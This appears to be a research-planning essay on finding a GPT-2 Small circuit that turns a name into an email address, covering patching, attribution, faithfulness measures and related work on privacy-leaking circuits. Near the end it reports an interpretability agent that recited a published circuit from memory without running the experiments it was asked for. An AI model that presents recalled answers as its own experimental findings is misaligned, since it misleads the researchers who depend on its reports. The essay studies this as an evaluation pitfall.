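TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the notebook Nanda told newcomers to copy, uses only single-token names and puts them at the same positions in every prompt. Otherwise a patching experiment could swap a first name for half a surname. The email task is stricter, because " Katy" in the prompt and both "Katy" and "katy" as possible answers should each be one token. TransformerLens has functions for checking how a string splits into tokens.

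If the researcher paired first names and surnames at random, GPT-2 Small would be unlikely to have memorised the resulting addresses. The researcher could also search OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training data, and drop any pair whose address appears there.

This selection would bias the list towards names that are also ordinary words, such as "mark" and "brown", because a lower-case name is usually a single token only if the same string is common in text. GPT-2 Small may handle these names differently from "katy". Once the researcher has a candidate circuit, the next prompts should therefore use names that split into more than one token. If "katy" splits into "k" and "aty", for example, the researcher could test whether the model continues "From: Katy Johnson <k" with "aty" and "From: Kevin Johnson <k" with "evin".

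### Measuring copying, case and format separately

A single score for the whole address would mix several abilities, so the study needs three logit differences.

| Ability | Logit difference | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | "katy" minus "mary" | From: Katy Johnson < |
| Case | "katy" minus "Katy" | From: Katy Johnson < |
| Format | underscore minus dot | From: Katy Johnson <katy |

To test copying, every prompt should come in two versions, with "katy" as the right answer in one and "mary" in the other. This is needed because the model gives some names higher logits whatever the prompt. According to TransformerLens, a bias just before GPT-2 Small's output gives " John" one logit more than " Mary", which makes it 2.7 times as probable if all else is equal. Averaging the results over both versions cancels this bias.

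The case measure compares "katy" with "Katy" rather than " Katy" (with a leading space), so that the two tokens differ only in capitalization. The model may still give one spelling a higher probability in general, so the informative number is how much the measure changes between prompts.

No single address format is correct, so the researcher can only look for what changes how likely the model is to use each one, for instance by adding an earlier line in which a colleague's address uses a dot.

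### One example, four altered prompts

Suppose every form of "Katy" and "Johnson" is one token, and "Katy Johnson" stands for one of the invented pairs. Each altered prompt changes one thing about "From: Katy Johnson <".

| What changes | Altered prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| First name | From: Mary Johnson < | "mary" now beats "katy" |
| Surname | From: Katy Peterson < | Little change in the first token, but "peterson" replaces "johnson" later |
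| Capitals | From: katy johnson < | "katy" still beats "mary", perhaps with a stronger preference for lower case |
| Bracket | From: Katy Johnson ( | A weaker preference for lower case |

The researcher would then patch outputs from each altered run into the original run, one component at a time. Patching from the Mary prompt should identify the components that carry the first name, possibly including head 9.9. The surname prompt is mainly a control. If patching from it changed the first token much, the model would probably not be handling the two names separately.

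The lower-case prompt helps locate where the model changes the case. If patching in a name-moving head's output from this run makes "katy" much more likely relative to "Katy", the head normally passes the capital along and something later removes it. If the patch makes no difference, the capital has probably been removed before the head writes its output. This test also needs " katy" to be one token, or the positions won't line up.

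The bracket prompt could reveal a component that always favours lower case after "<". The acronym tests may have missed this kind of constant contribution. But "(" can also introduce initials or a date, so the researcher should repeat the test with other endings.

### Tracing the result to heads and layers

Patching shows that a component matters but not whether it affects the output directly or through later components. Direct logit attribution measures the direct part. The final residual stream is the sum of what every component wrote, plus the original embeddings. To turn it into logits, the model rescales this vector and takes its dot product with an output vector for each token. If *d* is the output vector for "katy" minus the one for "mary", and *s* is the rescaling factor, then

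copying measure ≈ sum over all components of (component's output · *d*) / *s*, plus a constant.

Each term is one component's direct contribution. Replacing *d* with "katy" minus "Katy" gives the same breakdown for case. TransformerLens recommends starting from these contributions and working backwards through the model. It also suggests writing down hypotheses before running experiments, but warns against becoming too attached to them.

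The researcher can also use the weights for a check that doesn't depend on any particular prompt, by passing the model's vector for " Katy" through a head's OV circuit and seeing which tokens the result favours. They should test both the raw embedding and the vector after the early layers. If only the later vector leads to "katy", an early layer has prepared the lower-case form before the head copies it.

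| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A head lowers the case as it copies | For most names, its OV circuit favours "Katy" at least as much as "katy" |
| Late MLP layers lower the case | Replacing all their outputs with those from the "(" run leaves the case measure unchanged |
| The model favours lower case for every name | Changing "(" to "<" helps "katy" against "Katy" but does not help "mary" against "Mary" |
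| Induction finds the surname | "johnson" is just as likely after "<mary_" as after "<katy_" |

Testing whether the model uses lower case for every name requires no access to its internals, so this test should come first. The MLP test is less conclusive than it looks, because other components may compensate for the missing output. Agreement between patching, attribution and the weights would be much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

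### Testing the whole circuit

The researcher would next disable everything outside the proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a standard version of this test. They fix every connection outside the circuit at its value on the altered prompt and let the circuit respond to the original one. Faithfulness is then

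(circuit's score on the original − score on the altered prompt) / (full model's score on the original − score on the altered prompt).

A perfect faithfulness score is 1. In an invented example, if the full model had a copying score of 3 on the Katy prompt and −3 on the Mary prompt, and the circuit alone scored 2.4 on the Katy prompt, faithfulness would be 5.4/6, or 0.9.

A high score on this pair would not be evidence that the circuit explains case. Any component that favours lower case does so on the Mary prompt too, so the test leaves its contribution in place even if the component is outside the circuit. To test case, the researcher would have to repeat the test with the bracket prompt and the case measure. They should also average over many prompts, because Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts often come from a small denominator rather than a bad circuit.

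### Where to start looking

Sparse autoencoders have already produced several GPT-2 Small features whose machine-written labels mention email. The tokens each feature promotes give a first idea of whether it could help write "katy".

The layer 8 feature on Neuronpedia mostly promotes "gmail" and "yahoo", so it looks more relevant to the domain than to the name. A layer 3 attention feature, which Neuronpedia labels "email addresses and references to specific individuals", is more promising. The ten tokens it promotes most include "clinton" and "jen", in lower case with no leading space, as they would appear in an address. But "reply" and "ghazi" are also on the list, so the feature may have more to do with news about Hillary Clinton's emails. All 12 heads in the layer contribute to it, none with more than 10% of the weight.

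The labels can also mislead. Neuronpedia labels a layer 9 attention feature "email addresses and associated metadata", yet the ten tokens it promotes most all contain an equals sign. A label like this describes what a feature tends to occur with. To find out whether a feature matters, the researcher would set it to zero at "<" and repeat the three measurements. If addresses became less likely overall but "katy" kept the same lead over "mary", the feature would help the model predict that an address comes next, but not which name it contains.

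Newer tools such as *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) could speed up the search. This software builds a graph of the features behind a model's answer to a single prompt. It accepts logit differences as the target and lets users change features to check the result. But it implements the method of Ameisen and colleagues, so it too can miss why a head attends to " Katy" and not " Johnson". The paper lists ready-made transcoders only for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, so GPT-2 Small users would have to supply their own.

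Parameter decomposition takes apart the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into small pieces, and trained the pieces so that only a few should matter for any token. Most of the pieces they examined in one attention layer spanned several heads, so the method could help if no single head turns " Katy" into "katy". One piece responded to the word "it" with or without a capital or a leading space, and a case-insensitive match for names would need something similar.

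The method is not ready to use on all of GPT-2 Small, although earlier work applied a predecessor to one of its layers. It also has limits on the model Braun and colleagues studied. Pieces marked as unimportant should be safe to remove in any combination, but when an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination, the model's output held up reasonably well for about 20 search steps and collapsed by 160.

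### Circuits that leak personal data

In *PATCH*, the published work closest in subject, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) studied privacy by looking for circuits that reproduce personal information from training data. They fine-tuned six models, including GPT-2 Small, on court records. For each type of information, they took 1,000 passages and made an altered copy of each, changing "Mr. John Smith" to "Mr. Heidi Smith", for example. They then used an automatic method called EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and is much faster than patching connections one at a time. When they disabled the highest-scoring connections that all the circuits shared, GPT-2 Medium leaked 1.2% of the personal data, down from 8.5%.

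The study covers names, locations and race, but not email addresses. A version that covered them might still find a different circuit, because Hughes and colleagues measured leaks by having the models generate text from an empty prompt. There was no name to copy, so the information had to come from memory. With an invented name, there is no memorized address to recall, but the name is in the prompt.

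The circuit that builds an address from a name could share parts with the circuit that recalls a memorised address. To check, a researcher could run the same search on invented names and on addresses the model has demonstrably memorised, then compare the results. Shared heads alone would prove little, because in GPT-2 Small the circuits for names, locations and race had 77% to 88% of their components in common but only 38% to 48% of their connections.

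### Would the circuit survive a change of wording?

A circuit that explains how a model completes "From: Katy Johnson <" may not explain how it completes "name: Katy Johnson, email:". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the indirect object circuit on altered prompts. One adds "Mary was happy" to the prompt about John and Mary going to the store, before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice. According to the published explanation, the circuit rejects the repeated name, so it should fail on this prompt.

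The circuit still worked on the new prompts and outperformed the full model. Its faithfulness, measured here as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, rose from 0.895 on the original prompts to 1.285, and to 2.586 when the correct name appeared a third time. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which had removed the paths that would have carried information about Mary's repetition but kept the one for John's. The circuit therefore registered only John's repetition, which in effect revealed the answer. When they searched again on the new prompts, they found all 26 original heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections.

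The same flaw could inflate an email circuit's score. If the ablation removed every path from the surname, the circuit could never confuse "katy" with "johnson", and would score higher than the model it was supposed to explain. Scores well above 1 should therefore be a warning.

Wu and colleagues are less optimistic about reuse. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, they found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. Circuits for the indirect object and greater-than tasks also varied with the template. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much more stable circuits in larger models. In one case, the circuits found before and after rewording an instruction shared 74.9% of their connections, while circuits found from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%.

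Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Nainani and colleagues emphasise heads, while Wu and colleagues compare individual connections, which seem to change more easily. Automatic searches also add variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, found with different search settings. The searches selected 464 connections at least once, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a search on one indirect object prompt failed to find a faithful circuit, while searches on paraphrases of that prompt succeeded.

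For the email task, it would make sense to search each template separately, repeat each search on fresh names, and only then compare the circuits. The heads that move the name seem more likely to appear in more than one circuit than the components that detect when an address should come next, because "<" and "email:" are very different cues.

### Could an AI agent do the work?

Much of this study is repetitive enough to hand to an AI agent, but known circuits are a poor test of the agent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits to explain, including the acronym circuit. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers. But when asked about the indirect object circuit, Claude listed the heads and their roles from memory, without running any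 experiments. For another task, it didn't recognise the circuit but still guessed roughly the right mechanism.

The agent used at least some of the experimental evidence and did not rely on memory alone. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy on the indirect object task fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. The published answers are also not always reliable. One head in another model, described in earlier work as a previous-token head, gave most attention to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary text examples.

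The email task would be fairer in one respect, because there is no published list of heads for an agent to recite. The agent could still guess that head 9.9 copies the name from reading about related circuits. In a better test, the agent would predict the results of new patching experiments before running them, using names and templates it had not seen.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, as an agent claims, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On the acronym task, the human researchers' grouping of heads scored 0.16, random groupings scored −0.18, and the agent's groupings averaged −0.02. The check tests only whether the heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

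*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using 84 small circuits that implement known programs. It leaves out the indirect object task because agents might have memorised it. The best agents chose the right category for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks, though newer models would probably do better. These circuits have only about two components on average, and the agents were given them ready-made. In the email task, agents would also have to find the components, which makes the test more realistic but harder to mark. The task's main advantage is that agents can't have memorised an unpublished answer, and it would lose that advantage once somebody published the answer and later models trained on it.
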